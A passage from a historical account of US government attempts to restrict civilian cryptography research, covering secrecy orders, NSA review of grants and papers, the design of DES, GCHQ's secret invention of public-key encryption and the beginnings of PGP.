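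The NSA would not comment, so the account of its role comes from Shamir and others involved. Landau thinks the order would probably not have lasted anyway. Officially, it was lifted because the inventors were not American citizens. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army's reviewers would not have asked for it had they known this or known that the work was public. Landau suggests that the NSA wanted to preserve good relations with academics, many of whom were by then voluntarily sending it their papers before publication (an arrangement Davida had opposed).

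Landau considers whether the NSA alone should therefore review all such patents, and concludes that researchers are probably better off if several agencies are involved, because next time another agency might restrain the NSA. However, the rules favoured secrecy when agencies disagreed, since any one defence agency could obtain an order. In 1980, any one of the three armed services could request an order, but all three had to approve lifting it. More reviewers therefore meant more chances of an order, unless one agency was willing to argue with another on an inventor's behalf.

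### Orders in force today

The Act is still in use, and the number of orders has grown. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a compilation of Patent Office figures, shows 6,471 orders in effect at the end of September 2024. The House committee's highest figure for the years after 1951 was lower, at 6,149 at the end of 1958. The Patent Office issued 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders. The NSA requested two, after none in the previous four years.

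Private inventors still receive some secrecy orders: 29 in fiscal 2021, one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought such orders might be especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of nobody who had brought one.

Few recipients of secrecy orders petition for release. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), a routine notice about paperwork, estimates five petitions a year to rescind an order and twenty to modify one or permit some disclosure. The USPTO forwards each petition to the appropriate defence agency for a decision.

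## Research grants and voluntary review of papers by the NSA

The government could impose secrecy orders only on people who applied for patents, and most university cryptographers preferred to publish. The NSA had two other ways of influencing them. It first tried to get involved in the research grants that paid for their work. It could also ask to see their papers before publication.

### The NSA's visit to the National Science Foundation

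On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Fred Weingarten, who ran the NSF programme that funded research close to cryptography. They suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over all cryptographic work. Weingarten told them that he had checked this in 1975, when he held up new grants for six days until the NSF's lawyers reported that they could find no law reserving cryptography for the NSA. According to his memo of the meeting, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes, Corry and Boak then dropped the subject, apart from an offhand remark that they would have to get a law passed.

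The visitors also wanted to "coordinate", but did not clearly say what this meant. Weingarten agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment, but he refused to accept secret reviews, meaning advice to reject a project for reasons the NSA could not reveal. The NSF turned down proposals only for scientific reasons that it could document. In the same memo, he wrote that banks and postal services were starting to need security that only soldiers and diplomats had needed before. He thought the NSA feared what public research might reveal, but also wanted to remain the government's authority on cryptography. In his view, giving the agency such a large domestic role called for a debate at higher levels of government than "peanuts like me".

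Three weeks later Corry wrote to thank the NSF for its willingness to cooperate in considering "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who headed the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. He had agreed only to let NSA staff review the technical quality of proposals. In November he replied to Corry that the NSF would treat any comment from the NSA as an ordinary review, file it with the proposal, and give the applicant an unsigned copy on request. The condition was shrewd because an agency that objects to a project on secret grounds does not want the applicant to read the objection.

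The NSA had thereby gained early notice of what researchers were planning to do. Pierce's claim that it had acquired control of the NSF's funding of cryptology is too strong, at least for 1977. The NSF kept the right to fund whatever it liked, and in 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee found that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants, although some NSA officials had expressed concern about particular ones.

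In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested to Inman that the NSA fund some of this research through an unclassified university programme of perhaps $2–3 million a year. He reasoned that the NSF can often spend less on a field when an agency with a practical mission supports it, so funding for the sensitive work would shift to the NSA. Inman called the idea "most attractive" and promised to finish some preparatory work on it by mid-October. In late December Atkinson wrote to ask about his progress. The two agencies never held the meetings that were supposed to follow.

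### Adleman's and Rivest's grants

In 1980 two of the three inventors of RSA, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, had grant proposals under review at the NSF. On 14 August an NSF official called Adleman, a theorist who studied what makes some computations hard and others easy, to tell him that the foundation would not fund parts of his project. When Adleman asked why, the official said it was an "interagency matter". According to the journal *Science*, this was apparently the first time the NSF had refused a researcher money for reasons unrelated to the merit of the work. Inman called Adleman the next day and explained that the NSA wanted to fund the project.

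Adleman told *Science* that he would not accept the NSA's money "in the present climate". He had applied to a civilian agency and did not know what terms the NSA might set. He thought that if the NSA wanted to classify his results and he refused, it might cut off his funds and leave him no way to appeal. Rivest worried that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography to include basic computer science.

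Inman told *Science* that the NSA had been planning for some time to start making grants, and that these two proposals looked like good ones to begin with. Wallerstein, drawing on an NSF memorandum, gives a different reason. Inman had written to the NSF in July and August that the NSA had reviewed the two proposals and decided that the probable results would seriously harm national security if openly published. The two explanations are compatible, but the second makes Adleman's refusal look much more reasonable, because the NSA was offering to sponsor work whose results it had already judged too dangerous to publish.

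This put the NSF in an awkward position. It had no power to classify anything, but President Carter's executive order of 1978 required such agencies to pass on information that might need classifying to one that did have the power. In November 1980 its acting director, Donald Langenberg, wrote to *Science* and *Nature* that the NSF would go on funding cryptography while encouraging the NSA to develop its own programme, and that it would make sure its reporting rules were adequate to meet this duty. On 9 December the NSF approved Adleman's proposal after all, with new conditions in the award letter:

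1. Adleman had to notify the NSF immediately of any results that might require classification.
2. Before publishing such results, he had to give the NSF the option of reviewing them.
3. He then had to hold back publication until the review was over, provided it took no more than 60 days from the time the NSF received the material.
4. If the government classified the results, he had to help it secure all his related notes and papers.

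The letter added that the NSF expected basic research to be classified only "in very rare instances". Sixty days is also not long compared with the time journals take to referee a paper. The first condition was the problem, because it relied on the grantee to recognise a result that might need classifying. A professor without a security clearance had no good way of knowing which theorems would worry the NSA. Under the same rule, researchers might send in everything they wrote or nothing at all, depending on how nervous they were.

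The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. It also considered the clause unnecessary, because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated wording that both could accept, and the NSF made Rivest's grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter about it. (Rivest had mistakenly applied a year early, so the delay may not have cost him much.)

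Both grants therefore went ahead with civilian money. In April 1982, however, President Reagan replaced Carter's order with one that imposed a similar duty on grantees in general. Researchers funded by an agency without classification powers had to protect any information they believed required classification. Wallerstein observes that this left researchers to judge first whether their information was sensitive.

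The NSA made its first unclassified research grant in fiscal 1982, about four years after Atkinson suggested the idea, and made one award jointly with the NSF. Some academics had feared that NSA grants would end civilian support. According to Landau, theoretical computer scientists had not seen this happen by 1988, though some were disturbed by the growing share of their field's money that came from military sources.

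### Inman's call for legislation

A grant gives the government influence only over the person who accepts it, and Inman wanted something more general. In his October 1978 interview with *Science*, he asked for a discussion of what might lie between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom", and indicated that he would like powers over cryptography similar to those the government had over atomic energy.

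In a speech in January 1979, Inman repeated the agency's familiar arguments that published research would prompt foreign governments to improve their ciphers and might expose the principles behind American ones. He said he could not elaborate without revealing secrets. He thought halting research outside the agency would be "a disservice to everyone", but he wanted the government to consider whether it needed new powers to restrict domestic publication.

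He also said that an acceptable restriction would apply only to a central core of information likely to do discernible harm to national security, and that the law would define that core as clearly as secrecy allowed. The government would carry the burden of proof and would need a judge's approval, possibly from a special court equipped to handle secrets. Anyone who lost money as a result would receive full and prompt compensation.

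On paper, these protections were much better than those of the Invention Secrecy Act, and they partly met the Justice Department's objections to the export rules. The legislative proposal that the NSA later put to a group of academics seems to have been drafted less carefully. Pierce describes two versions, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Neither defined the core of protected information, and both would have made it a crime to publish an article on cryptography without a licence from the NSA. They only alluded to some kind of judicial review.

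Inman told the House subcommittee in March 1980 that none of the ideas outsiders had published so far was new to the government. He said much of the apprehension inside the NSA came from people who knew where their own thinking had led them and could guess where equally bright academics might be in ten years. If he was right, the NSA was asking for control over work that outsiders had mostly not yet done, and it could not cite a published paper as an example of the problem.

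He told the same hearing that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas", and that no system would work unless the people it regulated had agreed to it. David Kahn and George Davida, who sat on the panel with him, thought there should be no limits on the study of cryptography. When they doubted the danger, Inman replied that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the United States to lose vital information, but that he could not describe them in public.

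### The Public Cryptography Study Group

By then, Inman could negotiate with the Public Cryptography Study Group. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, had held a meeting in May 1979 in response to Inman's appeal and the secrecy order on Davida's cipher device. Participants recommended forming the group. The NSF paid for it, and its nine members first met in Washington on 31 March 1980.

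The chairman was Werner Baum, who had been chancellor of Davida's university at the time of the order. Davida represented the computer branch of the IEEE. The NSA sent its general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The other members were Ira Michael Heyman, the incoming chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley; an official of the professors' association; and representatives of four professional societies in engineering, computing and mathematics.

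Cipher Deavours, the *Cryptologia* editor, attended the second meeting as an observer. He thought few of the members knew any cryptology, and compared the exercise to asking biologists to assess research in physics. He pointed out that some members were or had been consultants to the NSA.

The members neither sought nor received security clearances. Schwartz suggested that, to make progress, they should accept provisionally and on faith that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. The group had been reluctant to assume this but adopted it as a working hypothesis. In May 1980 it voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint on publication, postponing the question of whether such a system would be desirable.

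The first system the group considered would have required researchers to send the NSA every paper dealing with cryptography, as the NSA defined the subject, before publication. The group rejected this because it had not been able to assess clearly whether secrecy was needed, and because it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary arrangement. The NSA's own secrecy thus weakened the case for compulsory review. The members were willing to assume a danger for the sake of argument and design a procedure around it, but not to impose a legal duty on their colleagues because of a danger that nobody would describe to them.

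In September 1980 a subcommittee under Heyman proposed a scheme that was "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors would choose whether to submit their papers, but if an author and the NSA could not agree, five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. The following month the full group asked Heyman to revise the proposal into a voluntary scheme.

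The group's final report, of February 1981, recommended a trial of the following arrangement:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
- It would decide which areas of research to cover, after consulting the technical societies.
- It would return manuscripts promptly, and would explain "to the extent feasible" any changes, deletions or delays it wanted.
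- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- No author or publisher had to take part, or to comply with any restriction that the NSA proposed.

The appeal committee was a sensible addition because it gave the author a hearing before a body on which the NSA's appointees were in the minority. But it had little to do with his legal position, since he could already ignore the NSA. An appeal mainly let him find out whether a more impartial group thought he should do so.

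Simultaneous submission probably helped authors more, because a journal could begin refereeing a paper at once and a slow review by the NSA did not by itself delay publication. Simultaneous submission also meant that referees might read a sensitive paper before the NSA had finished reviewing it.

### Davida's dissent

Every member accepted the recommendation except Davida, who wrote a minority report against restraints of any kind. He repeated what he had told Congress, that basic research in cryptography is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

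Davida thought the greater danger to national security was the exposure of American business to electronic espionage, and that the country's need for good civilian ciphers outweighed the NSA's needs. He called the agency's efforts to control the field "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful" and argued that the NSA itself would remain effective only if the field was allowed to progress.

Some of the government's own advisers held similar views. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) recommended that the government minimise existing restraints on exports and patents and support open research. But they also wanted a government mechanism for settling conflicts between private and military interests, a proposal Davida might have liked less.

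His prediction about compulsion was reasonable but seems to have been wrong. The NSA accepted the scheme only tentatively and was not bound by it. According to the journalist James Bamford, whom Pierce cites, the agency also threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate. But in 1984 Pierce was still asking Congress to create a limited form of compulsory review, and in 1988 Landau reported that the early fears of suppression had not come true.

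### How the scheme worked in practice

Foley reports that 25 papers had been submitted by the time of a congressional hearing in March 1982. Landau reports 35 for the same year, and Wallerstein about 46. The figures probably differ because the counts were made on different dates. Landau and Wallerstein agree that the NSA raised concerns about only two papers. Wallerstein says the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

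By the beginning of 1988, researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The NSA no longer gave exact figures for its objections, but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". Landau knew of at least one case in which a researcher had left work unpublished because the agency asked.

Nevertheless, the NSA disliked the precedent that the arrangement set, and it disliked having to review papers that journals were already considering. Its largest worry was that a "blockbuster", its term for a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through and seriously damage national security. It expected this to become significantly more likely as more people entered the field.

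The scheme had a real weakness, because a researcher who has just made the discovery of his career has the strongest reasons to publish quickly and the least reason to invite a delay. Public-key cryptography would have counted as such a discovery by most standards, and its inventors had published it several years before the scheme began. An agency can learn a great deal about a field's ordinary progress from a voluntary system, but it has no assurance that it will see the one paper it fears most.

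### A workable compromise or a failure?

Pierce thought the scheme had failed. He quotes Bamford, who wrote in 1982 that the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. Pierce says many of them saw it as an infringement of academic freedom and were uneasy about the NSA's role as a censor. One scientist turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his funding and his research, and a committee of the professors' association protested against this and other government actions. Pierce also points out that a voluntary scheme could not guarantee the NSA the uniform review it wanted.

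The last point is correct, but the claim that researchers ignored the scheme is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen people who published fewer than 100 papers a year. If researchers sent in 46 papers in about the first year and a half, that was about a third of the field's output, and perhaps more. The total of 500 by 1988 works out at about 70 a year. These figures don't show how many researchers cooperated. MIT was sending the NSA all its cryptography papers anyway, so a few cooperative institutions could account for much of the total while many individuals stayed out.

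Landau, a computer scientist, writes that the relationship between researchers and the NSA had become fairly comfortable by 1988. Some of her colleagues thought that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect on research, but she saw little of the tension of the late 1970s. She also noted that researchers who submitted their papers saved the NSA the trouble of finding out what its competitors were working on. Foley, writing three decades later, thinks the agency did better once it gave up censorship and cooperated. Inman presented voluntary review to Congress as a model in 1982, although it was much weaker than the mandatory review he had wanted.

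The later evidence favours Landau on participation and goodwill, but it doesn't show whether the scheme protected any secrets. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the changes to those two papers mattered, or whether any paper the NSA didn't review did harm.

The scheme may also have been popular because the NSA asked for so little. An author who sent in a manuscript in 1982 had about a 4% chance of hearing an objection and could publish regardless. If the agency had wanted changes in a third of the papers, researchers would surely have started to stop sending them in. The scheme's record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a field where the government objected often.

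Voluntary censorship already had a mixed history in the United States. Pierce recalls that during the First World War the government asked reporters to follow rules on what they could print, but the rules were largely ineffective because publications outside the arrangement carried the same information. In 1954 the Commerce Department tried to persuade businessmen not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, which also went badly. Voluntary censorship succeeded in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code identifying the kinds of military information that might help the enemy, and compliance was generally good.

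The war must have helped, but so did telling people what not to publish. The NSA could not do this well in cryptography without revealing what it knew, so it had to read the papers and decide case by case. That takes a lot of expertise and is workable only when there aren't too many papers.

Wallerstein gives similar reasons why other sciences might not be able to copy the arrangement. Cryptography was a small field, and most of its researchers were working colleagues. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself, so it could judge what a paper meant for its work. Few papers interfered with that work. He thought these conditions did not hold in other areas of science and technology, where the government would find it far harder to work out what any single paper meant for national security.

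The NSA's voluntary review of papers was an American arrangement based on goodwill, so it was unlikely to get much cooperation from foreign authors, and cryptography did not remain a mostly American field for long. In 1982 researchers founded their own society, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which went on to run regular conferences in the United States and Europe. The zero-knowledge scheme of Feige, Fiat and Shamir, which the Army tried to suppress in 1987, came from Israel.

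### Classify it or leave it alone

Scientists in other fields were also under pressure. Pierce reports that in August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense Departments threatened export penalties to force the withdrawal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an international symposium on optical engineering in San Diego. The main concern here was that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology.

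The National Academies had already set up a panel on the problem, and its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, came out that autumn with Wallerstein's paper on cryptography as an appendix. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was obtaining much American technology, but found that very little of it came through open scientific communication. It concluded that the government should leave the great majority of university research unrestricted and classify the research that needed secrecy. It also allowed for a narrow grey area between the two, where more limited controls might make sense.

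In September 1985, President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Those results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of results from federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government is supposed to classify them, and the directive provides no intermediate category for results that are unclassified but restricted.

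The directive would have given Adleman some of the certainty he lacked in 1980, since an official worried about a project would have had to classify it or leave it alone. But it makes an exception for restrictions under existing statutes, which include the export control laws. It also deals with government-funded research, so it does not directly protect a private researcher or a company.

The George W. Bush administration confirmed in November 2001 that NSDD-189 remained in effect, and the export regulations now exempt fundamental research, which they define in much the same way. The directive is still only presidential policy, however, so a president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

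## Discoveries that were kept secret, and how soon others made them

Classifying a result, or asking its author to withhold it, achieves little if somebody else finds the same thing a year later. Nobody outside the government can tell how long the results that the NSA asked researchers to withhold would have stayed unknown. But in two older cases, people kept an important discovery secret, as the government wished, and told the story years later, so the dates of the secret and public discoveries can be compared. One case was at IBM during the design of DES, and the other was at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA.

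### Two suspicions about DES

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, splitting them into two halves and putting them through sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with 48 of the 56 key bits, passes the result through eight substitution tables that each turn six bits into four, shuffles the output, and combines it with the other half. The halves then swap places. Combining two strings means comparing them bit by bit and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

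Most of the security depends on the tables, because every other step is linear, meaning each output bit is a simple sum of input bits. If the tables were linear too, anyone with some matching plain and encrypted text could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The tables were also the obvious place for a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only its designer knows how to use. The government published the tables in full but not the reasons for choosing them.

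In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Whitfield Diffie (1998) recalls hearing in 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a strong standard, because the agency might be unable to read messages encrypted with it, but would be badly embarrassed if it endorsed a weak one and somebody noticed. Thinking about this led him to trapdoors and "perhaps ultimately" to public-key cryptography. When the proposed standard appeared in March 1975, he thought the cipher might be sound but the key was rather short.

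The National Bureau of Standards held two workshops on the proposed DES in 1976. The one on its mathematics concluded that DES was sound, but participants complained that IBM had not shared all of its design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, IBM replied that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. (The committee dates this workshop to 1977, but the proceedings, by Branstad, Gait and Katzke, put it in September 1976.) Alan Konheim, a member of IBM's design team, recalls in *The EFS DES-Cracker* that the company did business all over the world and felt it had to respect the government's wishes.

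The committee's 1978 findings were mostly reassuring. It found that the NSA had "convinced" IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but that IBM had made all the decisions. The agency had certified that, to its knowledge, the cipher had no statistical or mathematical weakness. It had also recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES for transferring funds. This is some evidence of good faith, although an agency that thought only it could use a trapdoor might have done the same.

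### The attack IBM knew about

IBM was withholding information about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, explained this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He says that IBM's team knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack".

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker follows the difference between two messages through the sixteen rounds. He would soon lose track of a single message, because unknown key bits enter at every table. The strings 1010 and 1000, for example, differ only in the third place. When each is combined with the key 0110, they become 1100 and 1110, which still differ only in the third place. The same would be true with any other key, so the attacker knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key.

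An attacker can't be sure what the output difference will be, but he can make a good guess. For any given input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each output difference twice. The tables in DES are less even. In the first one, when the inputs differ by 110100, only eight output differences occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses that difference will be right a quarter of the time.

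By making a series of such guesses, an attacker can predict how a difference between two messages will travel through the whole cipher. He then sends a huge number of message pairs with the right starting difference to a machine that encrypts them with the secret key. When a pair comes out with the predicted final difference, his guesses about the differences in the middle were probably right too, and only some values of the key bits are consistent with those differences. With enough pairs, he can work out the key.

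IBM designed DES to make this attack difficult. The designers required that no output difference occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. They also arranged the tables and the shuffling so that a small difference in one round usually spread to several tables in the next, which means more of the attacker's predictions have to hold. The best pattern left to the attacker works over two rounds about once in 234 attempts, and it has to work six times in a row to cover the twelve rounds needed. The odds of that are about one in 160 trillion, so Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated that their attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages. A machine encrypting a million of these a second would take five years.

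Outsiders took a long time to find the method. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to break FEAL, a four-round cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir had started work on the method by then, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated it on a shortened version of DES without revealing how it worked. According to Coppersmith, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

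Coppersmith writes that IBM kept silent after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack, which works on many ciphers, and would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography. The concern was reasonable, because NTT presumably did not know about the attack when it designed FEAL, and some foreign governments' ciphers may have had the same weakness. But American companies could also have bought a weak cipher, and the people who knew how to break it would not have warned them.

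The lead was also incomplete. Shortly before Coppersmith's paper, Mitsuru Matsui devised a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs roughly a tenth as much text and does not require the attacker to choose the messages. One of IBM's criteria gave some protection against it. A stronger version of that criterion would have given more, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used it. Either the NSA did not know about linear cryptanalysis in 1974, or it saw no need to protect DES fully against it. (Coppersmith still considered it much harder than simply trying every key.)

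### How long would a 56-bit key last?

A chip that tested a million keys a second would take almost 2,300 years to try all 2^56 possible DES keys. A million such chips, with the keys divided among them, would take about 20 hours, and on average would find the right key in half that time.

Diffie first estimated that a machine that could break DES in a week would cost $650 million. By the time he and Martin Hellman published their calculations in 1977, they had reduced the estimate to $20 million and a day.

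The Bureau's other workshop, in August 1976, had discussed whether anyone could build such a machine. Officials said their existing equipment would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine would cost $10–12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try them all. One scientist expected that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. According to the National Bureau of Standards, participants also heard a forecast that logic chips would grow from about 3,000 gates (basic switching circuits) in 1975 to 250,000 in 1981. If the forecast was even roughly right, estimates based on 1976 chips would soon be out of date.

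Nobody publicly built the machine for another two decades. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built one in 1998 because government officials were still claiming that decrypting a single DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers. The EFF machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. That July it won a public codebreaking contest by finding a key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. It was slightly lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys, and a full search would have taken nine and a half days. The following January, with help from volunteers' computers, it found another key in under 23 hours.

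| | Diffie and Hellman's estimate, 1977 | EFF's machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | under $250,000 |
| Keys tested per second | about 1 trillion | 88 billion |
| Time to try every key | about 20 hours | about 9.5 days |
| Keys per second for each dollar | about 50,000 | at least 350,000 |

EFF got about seven times as much search speed per dollar as Diffie and Hellman had estimated for 1977, before allowing for inflation. That is a surprisingly small improvement given how much chips improved over those 21 years, and it suggests that Diffie and Hellman were too optimistic about what $20 million could buy in 1977. Ten years after their estimate, engineers were still developing chips that tested keys at about half the speed the pair had assumed. The comparison is also a bit unfair to EFF. According to the designers' account published by Rambus, most of its budget went on design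 work that it would not have had to repeat for a second machine.

Most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and there is no public evidence that they were wrong. But the government kept it for longer than ten years. The standards bureau, by then renamed NIST, recertified DES in 1988 and again in 1993, according to the National Research Council. Around the time of the second recertification, Wiener, an engineer at a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, worked out in detail how to build a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. The design, described in *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994), used mature technology to avoid guessing about future chips.

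The critics were therefore right that the key was too short, at least for the period in which people used DES. EFF's machine would have needed about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key, the length in IBM's original version. But the critics were wrong to suspect the tables, which protected against an attack they did not know about.

At the time, Diffie and Hellman could not have known which of their two suspicions about DES was correct: that its key was too short, or that its tables hid a trapdoor. Anyone could estimate the cost of trying every key from the number of keys and the price of chips. But judging the tables required the design criteria, and publishing those would have revealed the attack the tables were designed to resist. In 1976 a Stanford group that included Diffie and Hellman worked out several of the criteria by studying the published tables. This showed that the tables had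 a deliberate structure, but it could have been either a safeguard or a trapdoor.

The NSA lost some trust that it had arguably earned, because the best evidence in its favour was kept secret at its own request. The agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, and researchers who knew the key had been shortened had good reason to suspect that the agency had also changed the tables.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

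In the 1960s Britain's armed forces struggled to manage the enormous quantities of secret keys they had to distribute. James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis says he changed his mind after finding a wartime report from Bell Telephone, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient knew what he had added and could subtract it, so the caller did not need a key.

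Ellis wondered whether something similar was possible with ordinary encryption. The question came to him in bed one night, and within a few minutes he had proved that it was possible. But *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) gave only a proof in principle. It relied on imaginary lookup tables, one of which would have needed 2^200 entries to handle a message of about 20 letters. Ellis could not find a practical method and left the problem to colleagues who knew more number theory.

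Clifford Cocks solved it in November 1973. The method in Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, is essentially RSA. Here is a slightly simplified version with small numbers:

1. Bob picks two prime numbers, 5 and 7. He keeps them secret and sends Alice their product, 35.
2. Alice's message is the number 17. She raises it to the power 35, divides by 35 and keeps the remainder, 33, which she sends to Bob.
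3. Bob subtracts 1 from each of his primes and multiplies the results, 4 and 6, to get 24. He then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 35 and divides by 24. The number 11 works, because 35 × 11 is 385, which is one more than 16 × 24.
4. Bob raises 33 to the power 11 and divides by 35. The remainder is 17, Alice's message.

An eavesdropper sees 35 and 33, but she would need the two primes to find Bob's 11. She can easily factor 35, so the real method, like the Feige, Fiat and Shamir scheme, relies on products too large to factor. The main difference in RSA is that Bob chooses the power Alice uses, whereas in this method the power is always the product of the primes.

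Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, proposed a different method in January 1974, in which a message travels back and forth three times. He later simplified this into the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman also discovered. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson 1976), dated 10 August 1976, he apologised for the delay in writing it down, which was partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory". He had no proof that the method was secure, and he guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to generate 1,600 bits of key.

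GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997, when it put Ellis's history online a few weeks after his death. He had once told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did", according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019). Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so it does not show whether GCHQ ever used the idea.

Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to managing keys, and did not think of digital signatures. He seems right about signatures but too harsh about keys, because Ellis's 1970 report called setting keys remotely "one very profitable use for such a system", although Ellis thought there were obstacles to it. GCHQ also missed the knapsack ciphers that Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented at Cornell in 1977, although those turned out to be weak.

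### Why some secrets lasted longer than others

These are the gaps between each secret discovery and its first open publication:

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap | Secret work revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| The RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months | 1997 |
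| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years | 1994 |

The gap for key exchange is measured from the date of Williamson's note. Ellis says Williamson had the idea much earlier, so the true gap could be up to almost three years.

Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret the longest because few people outside government had reason to look for it. In 1974 hardly any modern ciphers were public, so outside researchers had little to study. DES then became the obvious target, but IBM had designed it to withstand this attack, so researchers who studied it got few promising results. They made their first progress against FEAL, whose designers had not protected it against the attack.

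Public-key cryptography, by contrast, solved a problem that civilians also had, the need to deliver keys in advance. Diffie and Hellman did not need a leak from GCHQ to start thinking about it. They became interested partly because they were suspicious of DES.

Publication also seems to have sped up the next step. At GCHQ, nearly four years passed between Ellis's proof and Cocks's method. In public research, RSA followed Diffie and Hellman's first paper on the subject by about ten months. This is only one comparison, and the later group may have had other advantages, but it fits Ellis's account that his weak number theory held him up. Unlike Diffie and Hellman, he could ask for help only from mathematicians who were cleared to know about the problem.

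The four cases are a small, non-random sample. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it would clearly bring no further benefit, usually because someone else has already published the same thing. If GCHQ or the NSA made a discovery in the 1970s that no outsider has matched, it is presumably still secret, and its gap would be longer than any in the table.

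## PGP and the court cases over publishing encryption code

By 1991 the methods of public-key cryptography had been in print for more than a decade, and nobody could make them secret again. The government could still try to block the export of working programs, because ITAR listed encryption software as a munition. These attempts led to a three-year criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had given away his program PGP, and to three lawsuits over whether computer code is speech.

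### Pretty Good Privacy

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that anyone with a home computer could encrypt email. In early 1991, a Senate bill included a nonbinding statement that communications systems should let the government read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann wanted people to be using PGP before Congress passed something stronger.

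PGP put together methods that other people had published. RSA is too slow for long messages, so the program used it only to deliver a key:

1. Alice's computer makes up a random key for this one message and encrypts the message with it, using a fast conventional cipher.
2. The computer then encrypts the random key with Bob's public RSA key.
3. Alice sends Bob both results.
4. Bob's computer uses his private key to recover the random key, and uses that to decrypt the message.

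Zimmermann released PGP for free in June 1991. A friend put it on American bulletin boards, other people copied it to the internet, and users abroad soon had it too. The conventional cipher Zimmermann had designed for it turned out to be weak. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped him write a second version, released in 1992, which replaced that cipher with a Swiss one. From then on, PGP was partly the work of foreign programmers, to whom American export law did not apply.

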